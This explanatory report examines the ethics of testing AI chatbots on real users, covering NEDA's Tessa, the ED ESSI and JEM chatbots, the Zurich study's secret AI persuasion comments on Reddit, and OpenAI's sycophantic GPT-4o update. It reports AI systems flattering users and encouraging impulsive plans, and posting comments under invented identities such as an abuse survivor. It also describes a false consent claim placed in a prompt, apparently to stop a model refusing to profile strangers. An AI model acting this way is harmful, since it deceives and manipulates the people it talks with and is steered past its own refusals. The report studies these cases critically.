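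The charity did have other reasons. Demand had more than doubled during the pandemic, and the helpline could not respond immediately to 46% of first contacts. Some people waited between six and eleven days for an answer, so the helpline was not safe for people in crisis either. Volunteers without crisis training were hearing from suicidal people, which also increased the charity's legal risk. One volunteer described messages from a suicidal girl who said she was 11 and whose parents didn't believe in eating disorders.

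Thompson said NEDA never intended Tessa to replace the helpline. But in a recording of the call on 31 March, the chair of NEDA's board told staff that the helpline would wind down "with a transition to Tessa", which he expected around 1 June. An email to volunteers the same day announced a move to AI-assisted technology and named Tessa. NEDA may not have believed the two services were equivalent, but staff and volunteers could hardly have avoided concluding that Tessa would replace the helpline.

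The trial could not support such a transition. It compared Tessa with a waiting list, not with trained volunteers. Its participants were women at risk, while the helpline also served children and people who were already ill. The developers had made the original study safer by referring people who were too ill for the programme to services that included the helpline, and closing it removed that protection.

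WIRED's *An Eating Disorder Chatbot Is Suspended for Giving Harmful Advice* (2023) reports that NEDA planned to direct people to Crisis Text Line, a general support service, and to a new website with more resources. NEDA could also have kept a smaller helpline open while it tested whether a chatbot gave suitable help to the people who contacted NEDA. The test would have needed a person ready to take over from the chatbot, because some users would have been in danger.

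### What the approval covered

A review board approves a study, which uses a particular version of the software with a particular group of people for a stated purpose. It does not certify a product for general release. By May 2023, all three had changed:

| | In the trial | On NEDA's website in May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Replies written in advance | The original programme plus generative answers |
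| Population | Women at high risk, with an average age of 21 | In practice, also people who said they had an eating disorder |
| Purpose | Preventing eating disorders | Prevention, and filling some of the gap that the helpline left |

If Cass had wanted to add the generative feature during the trial, the researchers would ordinarily have needed a review board's approval first. The Common Rule applied because two of the US National Institutes of Health had helped to pay for the study. Under the rule, a board must have written procedures to ensure that researchers promptly report proposed changes and wait for approval before making them, unless they need to remove an immediate hazard to participants. Researchers must also report unexpected problems that put people at risk.

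Fitzsimmons-Craft's team would therefore have had to explain the new feature to the board before any participant could use it. The board would probably have asked for test conversations about weight loss and for a new consent form, since participants had joined a study of a scripted programme. Once someone reported the snack advice, the team could have deleted it immediately and told the board afterwards.

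Chan and colleagues rewrote replies continually, and the full board could not have met to approve every edit. The rule lets one or more experienced board members approve minor changes without a full meeting. A board could also agree in advance that clinicians may edit prewritten replies, but that any feature that composes its own answers needs new approval. This arrangement would still fail if the software company changed the system without telling the researchers, so the contract has to forbid that.

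None of this applied on NEDA's website, because the trial had ended and offering Tessa to the public was a service rather than research. Nobody had to tell a review board about the upgrade, the complaints or the closure of the helpline. Medical device law, covered in a later section, has its own rules on software changes, but they apply only to products that count as devices.

Cass's upgrade is also an example of the untested changes Meyer complains about. The company appears to have given the new feature to all of NEDA's visitors without measuring what happened, so it did not run an experiment in the usual sense. A small trial with consent, in which eating disorder specialists read every generated answer, would have exposed fewer people and might have revealed the problem within days.

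A trial registration on Syfrah lists Fitzsimmons-Craft as the principal investigator of a later randomised study of teenagers aged 13 to 17. Veeva's *adolescent chatbot* page appears to describe the same study, with a planned enrolment of 400 teenagers who are at risk of an eating disorder but do not already have one. NEDA told Upworthy Science that Tessa would return only as a rule-based chatbot, but it does not seem to have come back to any public website.

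### ED ESSI: a chatbot for people who are already ill

Later developers of eating disorder chatbots have mostly kept to prewritten replies. In *The Effectiveness of a Chatbot Single-Session Intervention for People on Waitlists*, Sharp, Dwyer and colleagues (2025) tested a chatbot, ED ESSI, on people in Australia waiting for treatment. Health professionals and people who had recovered from an eating disorder helped design it and judged a rule-based chatbot to be the safest choice.

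Monash University's ethics committee approved the trial. All participants were at least 16 and gave written consent, and the committee accepted that those aged 16 and 17 could consent for themselves. The researchers excluded anyone whose doctor had recorded a high medical or psychiatric risk. Even so, the participants were much sicker than Tessa's. The lowest body mass index in the chatbot group was 13.2, and anything below 18.5 counts as underweight.

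Of the 60 people who completed the study, 30 spent half an hour with the chatbot and 30 received information sheets on the same topics. This control group addresses Attia's objection to the waiting list in Tessa's trial. After three months, the average eating disorder symptom score, on a scale of 0 to 6, had fallen from 4.0 to 3.1 in the chatbot group and from 4.0 to 3.7 in the control group. The chatbot group also improved more on anxiety and daily functioning. The paper's abstract lists less depression among these benefits, but the full results show no significant difference between the groups in how depression changed.

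By then, 28 people in the chatbot group had started treatment, compared with 21 in the control group. Sharp and colleagues suggest that early improvement encouraged people to begin. Differences in what people could afford could also explain the gap, because everyone had been offered an appointment and all eleven who had not started cited financial reasons. The difference in treatment may also have caused part of the later difference in symptoms. The trial was small and everyone knew who had received the chatbot, so the results are promising but not conclusive.

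ED ESSI could also alert the research team if an answer suggested danger. It did so once, and when the team followed up, the participant said they had triggered the alert by accident. The public version of Tessa relied on users to notice and report problems.

### JEM: released without a trial

The chatbot JEM offers information and short exercises to anyone worried about eating or body image. *Body Image and Eating Disorder Education Chatbot, JEM, in Australia and Canada* (Sharp, Marini and colleagues, 2026) covers the chatbot's first six months in each country, a total of 8,194 sessions. The developers released JEM without a randomised trial because demand for support was high during the pandemic.

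If a user types a phrase that suggests suicide or self-harm, JEM leaves the normal script and shows crisis services for their country. If it cannot match a message to a prewritten answer, it tells the user so, suggests using the buttons and also shows crisis contacts. The websites carry a warning that nobody monitors the conversations.

JEM also keeps the research separate from the service. Users can open a survey, read about the study and consent, or ignore the survey and keep using the chatbot. Those aged 13 to 15 must confirm that a parent has agreed, although nobody can check this in an anonymous survey. Koko could have used a similar arrangement, at least for research questions that did not require randomising what people received.

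The drawback of this approach is weak evidence. Only 230 people completed the main survey, and satisfied users may have been more willing to complete it. They rated their satisfaction at 76 out of 100 in Australia and 79 in Canada. In one exercise, average anxiety among Australian users fell from 63 to 54 out of 100, but there was no control group and users gave the second rating immediately after the exercise. More than half of the people in the main survey had used JEM because they thought they might have an eating disorder, so this is not a low-risk population.

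No user reported an adverse event, but Sharp and colleagues acknowledge that they did not assess all aspects of safety. Because the service is anonymous, they could not follow up with people who stopped using it. JEM's main protection is that experts can read every possible reply before a user does. Sharp and colleagues suggest that future versions might combine JEM's fixed rules with controlled generative features. Experts could then no longer read every possible reply in advance, and the surveys so far could not show whether the new replies were safe.

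## The University of Zurich's undisclosed AI comments on Reddit

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written comments in a debating forum on Reddit to test whether AI could change people's minds. Some comments were written as if by invented people, including a survivor of sexual abuse. Unlike Facebook's news feed study, this project went before an ethics committee in advance. The committee advised the researchers to inform participants as much as possible and to follow the forum's rules. Its advice was not binding, and the researchers went ahead without asking anyone for consent.

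### How the experiment worked

The forum, r/ChangeMyView, has almost four million users. Users post opinions they accept may be wrong, and others try to change their minds. Every direct reply must challenge at least part of the view. If a comment makes the poster reconsider, the poster awards its author a "delta" (∆). The forum's rules forbid bots and undisclosed AI content.

The researchers described their method in *Can AI Change Your View?*, an extended abstract that they circulated without their names. A language model first screened new posts and dropped any that called for knowledge of events after 2023. Software then randomly assigned each remaining post to one of three conditions, keeping the mix of topics and reading difficulty similar:

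- **Generic.** The models that wrote the reply saw only the post's title and text.
- **Personalised.** Another model first read the poster's last 100 posts and comments and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation. The writing models then used these guesses.
- **Community aligned.** A version of GPT-4o wrote the reply after further training on comments that had earned deltas in the past.

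For each post, the software generated 16 draft replies, and a model picked the best in a knockout tournament. A researcher checked each comment for harmful content. A partly automated account then posted it after a random delay, typically about 15 minutes.

The team started with 34 accounts, but Reddit shadow-banned 21 of them, hiding their comments from other users. Ho (2025), in *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum*, reports that the bans came within two weeks and that the other 13 accounts together posted 10 to 15 comments a day.

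Over four months the accounts commented on 1,061 posts. The researchers excluded every post that had since disappeared from the forum, which left 478. The Decoder reported a total of 1,783 comments and 137 deltas. Comments presumably outnumbered posts because the accounts also answered people who replied to them.

### What the comparison with human commenters shows

The researchers counted a human comment as successful if it replied directly to the post and led to a delta anywhere in the discussion beneath it. They also ranked the AI against individual users who had written at least 30 comments in the previous year, and against "experts", who had earned at least 30 deltas before that year began.

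| | Share earning a delta | 95% confidence interval | Percentile among active users | Percentile among experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 18.0% | 13% to 25% | 99th | 98th |
| Generic | 16.8% | 12% to 23% | 98th | 96th |
| Community aligned | 9.0% | 5% to 14% | 88th | 75th |
| Human comments | 2.7% | 2% to 3% | | |

The claim that AI was three to six times as persuasive as humans comes from dividing the AI rates by the human rate of 2.7%. Chance cannot explain a gap that large. Careless human commenters cannot explain all of it either, because the two more persuasive AI conditions also outperformed nearly all of the forum's most successful debaters.

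The excluded posts are a bigger worry, since they made up 55% of the total. People who delete a post may be less open to persuasion than those who leave it up. If the three groups were about the same size, roughly 70 of the 478 remaining posts produced a delta for the AI. Suppose that none of the excluded posts would have done so. The overall success rate would then be

70 / 1,061 ≈ 6.6%,

which is still more than twice the human rate. The advantage therefore probably survives this problem, though it might be much smaller than the headline figure.

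The nature of the advantage is less clear. People choose which posts to answer, while the software assigned posts at random from a screened set. Each AI comment was also selected from 16 drafts, far more than most people would write for one reply. Speed was another possible advantage, but the result held after the researchers adjusted for it. A delta is also only a public acknowledgement made during a conversation, and nobody checked later whether the posters still held their new views.

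The most serious problem is that some comments were lies about who was speaking. A man's account of his own abuse carries more weight than a general argument, and honest human commenters could give such an account only if it had happened to them. The abstract gives no separate success rate for comments with invented experiences, so it doesn't show how much of the AI's success came from better arguments rather than false testimony.

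The experiment also produced no good evidence that personal profiling worked. The personalised condition beat the generic one by 1.2 percentage points, but with about 160 posts in each group the standard error of that gap is

√(0.174 × 0.826 × 2/160) ≈ 4.2 percentage points.

Profiling people without their knowledge was one of the most intrusive parts of the study, and the study was too small to detect a modest benefit from the profiling.

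According to the abstract, no user raised the concern that AI had written the comments, which the researchers took as a sign that networks of AI accounts could blend into online communities. The accounts may have blended in among users, but Reddit's systems evidently could detect many of them, since Reddit had caught 21 of the 34 almost immediately.

### The invented identities

On 26 April 2025, the forum's moderators published a long account of the experiment, *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* (CMV Mod Team, 2025). It listed comments written as if by various people, including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse, a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter and a patient who had received poor care in a foreign hospital. Another comment accused members of a religious group of causing hundreds of innocent deaths.

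404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reproduces several of these comments. One appeared in February under a post about sexual violence against men. Its supposed author said that a 22-year-old woman had abused him and several other children when he was 15, but that he was "not especially traumatized" and found his story weirdly interesting to dissect. A real survivor could have taken this as another survivor's view of how much such abuse should hurt.

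The researchers told the moderators that they had manually checked every comment for harm, so someone on the team must have read the comment about abuse and approved it. Unlike the companies and charities behind Tessa, the Zurich team had a working safeguard, but they applied the wrong standard. A simple rule to reject any draft that claimed a personal history would have removed the worst deception and left the rest of the experiment intact.

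The prompt for profiling users contained another falsehood. According to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, it stated that the users "have provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data", and that the model need not worry about ethics or privacy. The users had done neither. The researchers presumably added the claim of consent so that the model would not refuse to profile strangers. Whoever wrote it knew that this kind of work normally requires consent.

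### Why nobody could know who was vulnerable

Reddit users write under pseudonyms, and the researchers never asked them anything about themselves. The researchers used a model to profile posters on five traits, none of which concerned mental health, trauma or a recent crisis. The model's age categories began at 18 to 24, so it could only have classed a 15-year-old as a young adult or as "unknown". In the other two conditions, the researchers did not profile the posters.

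Complete information about the posters would still have covered only some of the people affected. Anyone could read the comments and join in, and a thread about sexual violence is likely to attract people who have experienced it. The data would not have recorded readers who left upset.

The researchers could still have reduced the risk without identifying anybody, by avoiding dangerous topics. They already used a model to check whether each post depended on recent events, and the same step could have excluded posts about rape, abuse or suicide, much as the HAILEY study filtered out posts about self-harm. Such a filter would have missed some cases but would probably have caught a post openly about sexual violence.

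### What the ethics committee advised

In 2024, the Ethics Committee of the Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences reviewed a project on using AI to reduce polarisation in political debates about values. The Reddit experiment was one of the project's four studies. A university spokesperson told 404 Media that the committee had considered this study "exceptionally challenging". It had advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules.

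The researchers replied to critics that the committee had approved their approach and accepted that prior consent was impractical. Both accounts could be true, because "as much as possible" could mean telling participants very little. The advice on the platform's rules was not open to interpretation in this way, and the researchers admitted to the moderators that they had broken the rule against AI comments. They apologised, but said the topic was important enough to justify breaking it.

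The researchers could do this because the committee only gives opinions, whereas an American IRB's refusal is binding. The University of Zurich's *Geschäftsordnung der Ethikkommission der Philosophischen Fakultät der Universität Zürich* (2020), the committee's rules of procedure, allows it to judge a project positively, negatively or positively on certain conditions. The university described all these assessments as recommendations and said the researchers were responsible for their own project.

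Swiss law requires researchers to apply to a cantonal ethics committee only if they aim to learn about human diseases or about the structure and function of the body. The University of Zurich's *Wegeleitung für Ethik-Anträge an die Ethikkommission der Philosophischen Fakultät* (2025), a guide for applicants to the faculty's ethics committee, explains that the aim determines whether the law applies and that purely behavioural data usually fall outside it. So an AI comment by a false trauma counsellor would need the stronger cantonal review in a study of trauma but probably not in a study of political persuasion, although the same survivor might read it in either case. The American rules have a similar gap.

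The moderators also complained that, after the committee reviewed a plan to use arguments based on values, the researchers switched to "personalized and fine-tuned arguments" without consulting it. If so, two of the three conditions were not in the plan the committee reviewed.

The committee's procedure made such a change easy. Researchers could submit a group application covering several related studies before all the details were settled. They were supposed to apply again only if a change meant that they could no longer clearly answer "no" to a question on the checklist. Because the comments were undisclosed, the answer to the question about taking part unknowingly was presumably "yes" from the start, and making the deception more personal would not change it. Having the AI pose as an abuse survivor should have led to a new application because of the question about psychological harm, but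 the researchers themselves decided how to answer that question.

Binding powers would have helped, since the committee could have required the moderators' permission, but they would not have solved everything. Samia Hurst, a bioethicist at the University of Geneva, said in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* that she would have required that permission, but might not have foreseen that the AI would pose as a therapist or an abuse victim. A committee can't review comments before a model writes them, but it can set rules for what the model may claim and ask to see a sample after the first week.

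### Testing the researchers' defence

The researchers argued that asking for consent would have spoiled the experiment, that the risk was low and that the public needed the results. The Common Rule does not normally govern a Swiss university's research, but its conditions for waiving consent are a reasonable standard: the risk must be minimal, there must be no practicable alternative, the waiver must not harm people's rights and welfare, and they must be informed afterwards where appropriate. Hurst would apply nearly the same conditions and would also ask whether the likely gain in knowledge justified the waiver.

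The researchers' scientific argument for not seeking consent had merit. Earlier studies often used paid volunteers who knew that researchers were watching. People who expect persuasion may resist it or play along, and a malicious user of AI would not warn anyone. A consent form on every post would have changed the conversations.

But people can agree to an experiment without knowing which messages come from AI, as the scientific peer reviewers mentioned earlier did. The team could have invited forum members to volunteer for several months of debates in which some opponents would be AI, though the participants would have been somewhat more suspicious and less typical.

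The moderators also pointed out that OpenAI had recently tested how persuasive its models were on a downloaded copy of r/ChangeMyView's posts, without experimenting on anyone who had not consented. This largely undermines the claim that a live test was necessary. Researchers can have a model reply to old posts and ask willing readers to compare its replies with those people wrote. They cannot learn this way whether the original poster would have changed their mind, or whether a busy forum would notice a network of bots.

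The researchers' abstract cites earlier studies in which language models matched or outperformed people at persuasion, and some in which the models changed opinions durably. The live test could show that similar effects occur among people who don't know they are in a study. That is valuable, but it adds much less than it would have if there were no earlier evidence. But the moderators went too far when they wrote that the research demonstrated "nothing new".

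The ethics committee initially sided with the researchers on risk. According to the moderators, it responded that the risks, including trauma, were minimal. The best argument for this view is that Reddit users already encounter liars, trolls and bots, so one more false comment adds little to the risks of daily life. The researchers likewise said their 10 to 15 comments a day were negligible among the forum's 7,000.

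The danger to a reader depends on what a comment contains, not on the AI accounts' share of the day's comments, which was about 0.2%. Each of the 1,061 posters received a reply from one of these accounts. Hurst thought that posing as a trauma therapist would probably have taken the study out of the low-risk category, because people do not share traumatic events in everyday life. Casey Fiesler of the University of Colorado also rejected the description "low risk", saying in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* that the users' reaction showed the study had done harm.

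Nobody has shown that the comments traumatised a particular person, and most of them may have been as harmless as the abstract's example, an argument about teachers' pay. A study limited to such topics, with no invented identities, might well have posed minimal risk. But the study that the researchers ran posed more than minimal risk, which alone would rule out a waiver of informed consent under the Common Rule.

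The public interest argument cannot make up for this, because all the conditions must be met. Angeliki Kerasidou, a bioethicist at Oxford, told Ho that high social value can justify deception in research, but she also stressed working with the communities involved. The researchers' concern about manipulation by AI was reasonable, and it also gave the forum's members good reason to want a say in the study.

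### Deception and the duty to explain it

Zurich's committee already had stricter rules on deception than the outcome suggests. Under its rules of procedure, a project is ethically acceptable only if it follows the Swiss Psychological Society's guidelines, among others. The University of Zurich's *Tipps zur Erstellung eines Ethik-Antrags* (2025), a list of advice for applicants, quotes the rule from those guidelines that deception is permissible only if the expected benefit outweighs it and the research cannot achieve its purpose honestly. Concealing which comments came from AI might meet that test in some studies, but inventing an abuse survivor would not, because the researchers could measure persuasion without one.

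Researchers who deceive people must also debrief them, explaining afterwards what was false and why. The committee's 2025 guide requires this immediately after data collection ends. If researchers collected the data covertly, they must also get participants' written consent before using it.

The researchers disclosed the experiment by writing to the moderators in March 2025. The moderators waited for the university's response to their complaint before telling the forum, so most users learned of the experiment at least several weeks after it ended. The researchers could have written directly to every poster, because they knew each account name.

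Hilbig and Thielmann, two psychologists who have written about deception in web-based research, point out that people who leave an online study by closing the browser never receive the debriefing or the chance to withdraw their data. Reddit posters were easier to reach because their accounts usually still existed, but the researchers had no way to contact people who had only read the comments. The best they could have done for these readers was to add a correction to every comment they could still edit, so that anyone returning to the thread would find it.

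Debriefing can also harm people. A person who was comforted by a fellow survivor's story, or who described their own abuse in reply, might be distressed to learn that a model had written the story. That risk is a reason to avoid using such stories and to offer support along with the explanation, but it is not a good reason to leave the person deceived.

### Harm to the forum as a community

Even if all 1,061 posters had agreed to take part, other users would still have found that some of the people they had argued with were invented. Sara Gilbert, research director at Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab, asked whether people would now trust that they were not talking to bots, and whether the forum could serve its purpose if they didn't. A forum for changing one's mind depends on that trust more than most forums do. One moderator, Logan MacGregor, told Ho that he had left most other social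 media and joined r/ChangeMyView because it was "a safe human place".

Individual consent does not protect this shared interest, because each person can agree only to risks to themselves. Hurst compared the forum to a school, where researchers ask the administration before studying pupils. She thought the moderators had a similar role as the community's protectors. The moderators said they would have refused. A refusal would have inconvenienced the researchers, but it would not have made consent "impracticable" under the waiver criteria.

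A reasonable objection to giving moderators a veto is that members do not usually elect them, and moderators may have their own reasons to block research, especially research on how they treat members or on extremist forums they run. This matters little in the Zurich case, because the moderators of r/ChangeMyView had cooperated with many studies and told Retraction Watch that they were happy to provide data and help. They objected to researchers manipulating members instead of observing them, and doing so without asking.

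The Coalition for Independent Technology Research's *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest* (2025) argues that the experiment also wronged the marginalised people whom the AI impersonated and other researchers, who depend on public trust. When the AI posed as "a Black man" to comment on Black Lives Matter, it misrepresented people who may never have visited the forum. The coalition also feared that companies would use the scandal to restrict outside research while continuing to experiment on their own users, which it said they had done after the Facebook study.

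### Sanctions and rule changes

The university gave the principal investigator a formal warning before the public knew about the experiment. At first it defended publication. The committee said it had no legal power to prevent publication, and that suppressing the results would be disproportionate given the importance of the findings. The moderators replied that publication would reward the researchers and encourage others to run similar experiments.

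Two days after the moderators' announcement, Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment wrong "on both a moral and legal level" and said the company was making formal legal demands of the university and the researchers. Reddit also banned the accounts. The university then announced that the researchers had decided of their own accord not to publish. By late May, the researchers had apologised and Reddit was doing more to verify that users were human, according to Marketplace's *Controversial Reddit AI study raises wider ethical concerns* (2025). Neither Reddit nor the university appears to have announced the outcome of the legal demands.

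Withholding the paper was a fitting penalty, but it has left outsiders without the full data they need to check the still-circulating claim that AI was three to six times as persuasive as humans.

The committee promised stricter review and coordination with online communities before experiments. The clearest change is in the University of Zurich's *Checkliste für die Selbstbeurteilung von Studien auf ethische Unbedenklichkeit* (2026), the form researchers use to assess their own studies. It includes a question on whether a project may conflict with the norms of the participants' community or platform. The Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences Ethics Committee's *Checklist to Self-Assess Studies Concerning Their Ethical Safety* (2022), apparently an earlier version of the same form, has no such question. The notes to the 2026 form mention online platforms with their own rules, recommend working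 with their representatives, and warn that research can harm a group even when it respects each participant's rights. Researchers may still depart from local rules if they weigh and justify the ethical consequences.

Other parts of the system have changed less or become weaker. The 2022 form makes an application to the committee "mandatory" after any worrying answer, while the 2026 form only recommends one. The 2025 guide still allows group applications for up to four years and lets researchers decide whether a change needs another review. The University of Zurich's general AI guideline, *Leitfaden zur Nutzung von KI-Systemen* (April 2026), requires people to declare AI content they publish without substantial revision. Read literally, that would cover comments like those on Reddit, although it is not a research ethics rule. None of these documents gives the faculty's committee the power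 to stop a study.

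## OpenAI's GPT-4o update and live testing on ChatGPT users

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users, confirm their doubts and encourage their anger and impulsive plans. The company had first tried the update on a small number of users, who liked it. OpenAI withdrew it within days of releasing it to everyone. Unlike Koko and Tessa, ChatGPT is a general product that most people use for things like homework, work and recipes. But it has so many users that a test on even 1% of them will include thousands of people who are suicidal or losing touch with reality.

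### How OpenAI trained and tested the update

ChatGPT's default model at the time was GPT-4o, which OpenAI had launched in May 2024 and updated several times. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company makes these updates. The model first learns from examples of ideal replies. It then writes its own replies to prompts, and several "reward signals" score them on qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like them. Training makes high-scoring replies more likely.

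The April update combined several changes that had each looked good alone, including fresher data, better use of ChatGPT's memory of earlier chats, and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. A sycophantic model seeks human approval at the expense of everything else. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* explains that it may exploit the quirks of the people judging it instead of giving better answers.

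OpenAI has not published the weights it gave to each signal, but an invented example shows how the balance can tip. Suppose someone asks about a bad business plan. An honest reply scores 8 out of 10 on the main signal and 5 on user approval, while a flattering reply scores 6 and 9. If the main signal has 80% of the weight, the honest reply wins:

0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 5 = 7.4, against 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 9 = 6.6.

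If the main signal's weight falls to 60%, the flattering reply scores higher, 7.2 to 6.8. Training then pushes the model towards flattery, even though what each signal measures hasn't changed.

OpenAI checked the update in four ways before releasing it:

| Check | What it involved | What it showed |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Fixed sets of test questions on maths, coding, chat and personality | Generally good results |
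| Safety evaluations | Mostly misuse by malicious users, plus answers on topics such as suicide and health | Good enough to go forward |
| Expert testing | Staff talking with the model at length | Some testers thought it felt slightly off |
| A/B tests | A small number of real users, with OpenAI tracking ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage | Users liked it |

None of these checks specifically measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published rules for its models already discouraged it. The company relied on the good numbers despite the testers' subjective doubts, and later called this the wrong decision.

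OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April, and it reached all users the next day. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night, as a quick partial fix, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began moving users back to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's account does not mention asking users in the A/B test for consent or telling them about the test. Those asked to choose between two replies would have realised that OpenAI was comparing something, but those who were just given the new model would not. The test was privately funded, so it fell outside the Common Rule.

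### The warnings before release

For the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some of whom spoke with the company's approval and others anonymously. They report that OpenAI's engineers made many candidate versions of the GPT-4o update and narrowed them to a handful that did best on intelligence and safety tests. In the A/B tests, users preferred the replies of a version known internally as HH and were more likely to come back to it daily.

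Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, then tried HH and said it felt off, too eager to keep the conversation going and too extravagant in its praise. Three employees told the reporters that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. The team may have discussed the problem on Slack without recording it as a formal finding. If the employees are right, some of OpenAI's staff had identified the fault, but the company had no rule that allowed their judgment to block a release.

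There were earlier signs too. In March, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other leaders received many emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. In 2020, Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, had found that the company's technology sometimes answered questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts with disturbing, detailed guidance. She told the reporters that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". Anthropic, a competitor, had a test for sycophancy by 2022.

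The rollback did not fully solve the problem. It restored a late-March version, known as GG, which OpenAI described as more balanced. But Altman had admitted that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. OpenAI kept GG because an older version would have been worse at maths, science and coding. An A/B test comparing HH with GG could only have shown whether HH was worse than a model that already had the same fault.

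### How user approval can favour a harmful version

An average can easily hide harm to a small group. Suppose that 50% of people who use the old model return the next day. The new model raises this to 51% for most users but drives away every one of the 0.15% who are suicidal. Its overall rate is

0.9985 × 51% + 0.0015 × 0% = 50.9%,

so it still beats the old model comfortably.

Distressed users may keep using ChatGPT. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a corporate recruiter in Toronto whom ChatGPT convinced that he had invented a mathematical formula that would break the internet. Someone in that state may talk to the chatbot for hours, rate its replies highly and come back every morning. By OpenAI's measures, that person would count as a success for the update. Reporting results separately for vulnerable users would not fix this if the only results were ratings and return visits, because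 the harmful version might score higher in that group too.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Hannah Wong, defended tracking return visits on the ground that they show ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. For most people that is probably true. The same number also goes up when someone cannot stop, and in a study that OpenAI ran with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, covered in the next section, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. (That doesn't show that heavy use caused them, since lonely people may use a chatbot more.)

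A person also gives a thumbs-up seconds after reading a reply, long before finding out whether it was good advice to quit their job or stop taking a medicine. OpenAI admitted in its first statement, quoted on its forum in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

The April test would have been seriously flawed even without any vulnerable users, because OpenAI trained the update partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and then judged it by the same kind of ratings. A model that has learned to win approval will do well on a test of approval, so the A/B test was a poor check on the training. Picking the winner from several candidates also made OpenAI more likely to end up with the one that flattered people most effectively.

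### How many vulnerable people a test includes

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. About 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and about 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

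ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time. If OpenAI gives a new version to 1% of them, the expected number of people with signs of suicidal planning who get that version each week is

800,000,000 × 0.0015 × 0.01 = 12,000.

By early December 2026, ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*. If the rate is still the same, the number rises to 18,000. The other two groups work out as follows:

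| Signs in a given week | Share of users | All of ChatGPT, 800 million users | In a 1% test | All of ChatGPT, 1.2 billion users | In a 1% test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1,200,000 | 12,000 | 1,800,000 | 18,000 |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 5,600 | 840,000 | 8,400 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.15% | 1,200,000 | 12,000 | 1,800,000 | 18,000 |

One person can show several of these signs, so adding the rows together could count some people more than once. The 1% is an assumption, since OpenAI has only said that it tests on a small number of users. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If the later rate applied then, a 1% test of HH would have included about 7,500 people with signs of suicidal planning.

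The rates are uncertain. OpenAI warns that such conversations are rare and hard to detect, and that it has to accept some false alarms to catch a useful share of the real cases. But the rates also leave out suicidal people who never mention it to ChatGPT. Mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company may be understating the risk, because studies suggest that 5% to 15% of people are prone to delusional thinking. At those rates, a test on 1% of 800 million users would include between 400,000 and 1.2 million such people. Most of them will never have a crisis, but constant agreement is most dangerous for this group.

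Testing on this scale does have one advantage. Unlike the crisis app in the first section, OpenAI has enough users to detect a rise in a rare harm. Suppose 10% of the 12,000 people with signs of suicidal planning get at least one dangerous reply from the old model, and 11% of another 12,000 get one from the new model. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.105 × 0.895 × 2/12,000) ≈ 0.4 percentage points,

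so a rise of one point would be 2.5 standard errors, enough to count as a warning. OpenAI could have found such a difference in a week if it had been looking. In April 2025 it wasn't. Its investigators searched conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for self-harm or psychological distress.

Looking for these signs requires software, and sometimes people, to read very private conversations, and some users would object to that more than to the test itself. Leaving distressed users out of tests would require the same monitoring. It would also mean that suicidal people would first use each new model after its general release, when there are a hundred times as many of them as in a 1% test.

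### Harms that appear only in use

OpenAI argues that its tests before release will never catch everything and that real use helps it spot subtler problems. This is largely right, because offline tests use conversations that somebody chose or wrote in advance, whereas users talk to ChatGPT for months, and its memory carries details from one chat to the next. After the parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who killed himself, sued the company in August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. OpenAI now writes long test conversations, but testers can't easily reproduce the way a lonely person grows more attached to ChatGPT over several months.

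A team from Stanford University and Common Sense Media, a children's media charity, tested GPT-5, the model that replaced GPT-4o. They found it better at recognising mental health problems but still unable to detect harmful patterns over many exchanges. A company that did no live testing would find this kind of failure only after releasing the model to everybody.

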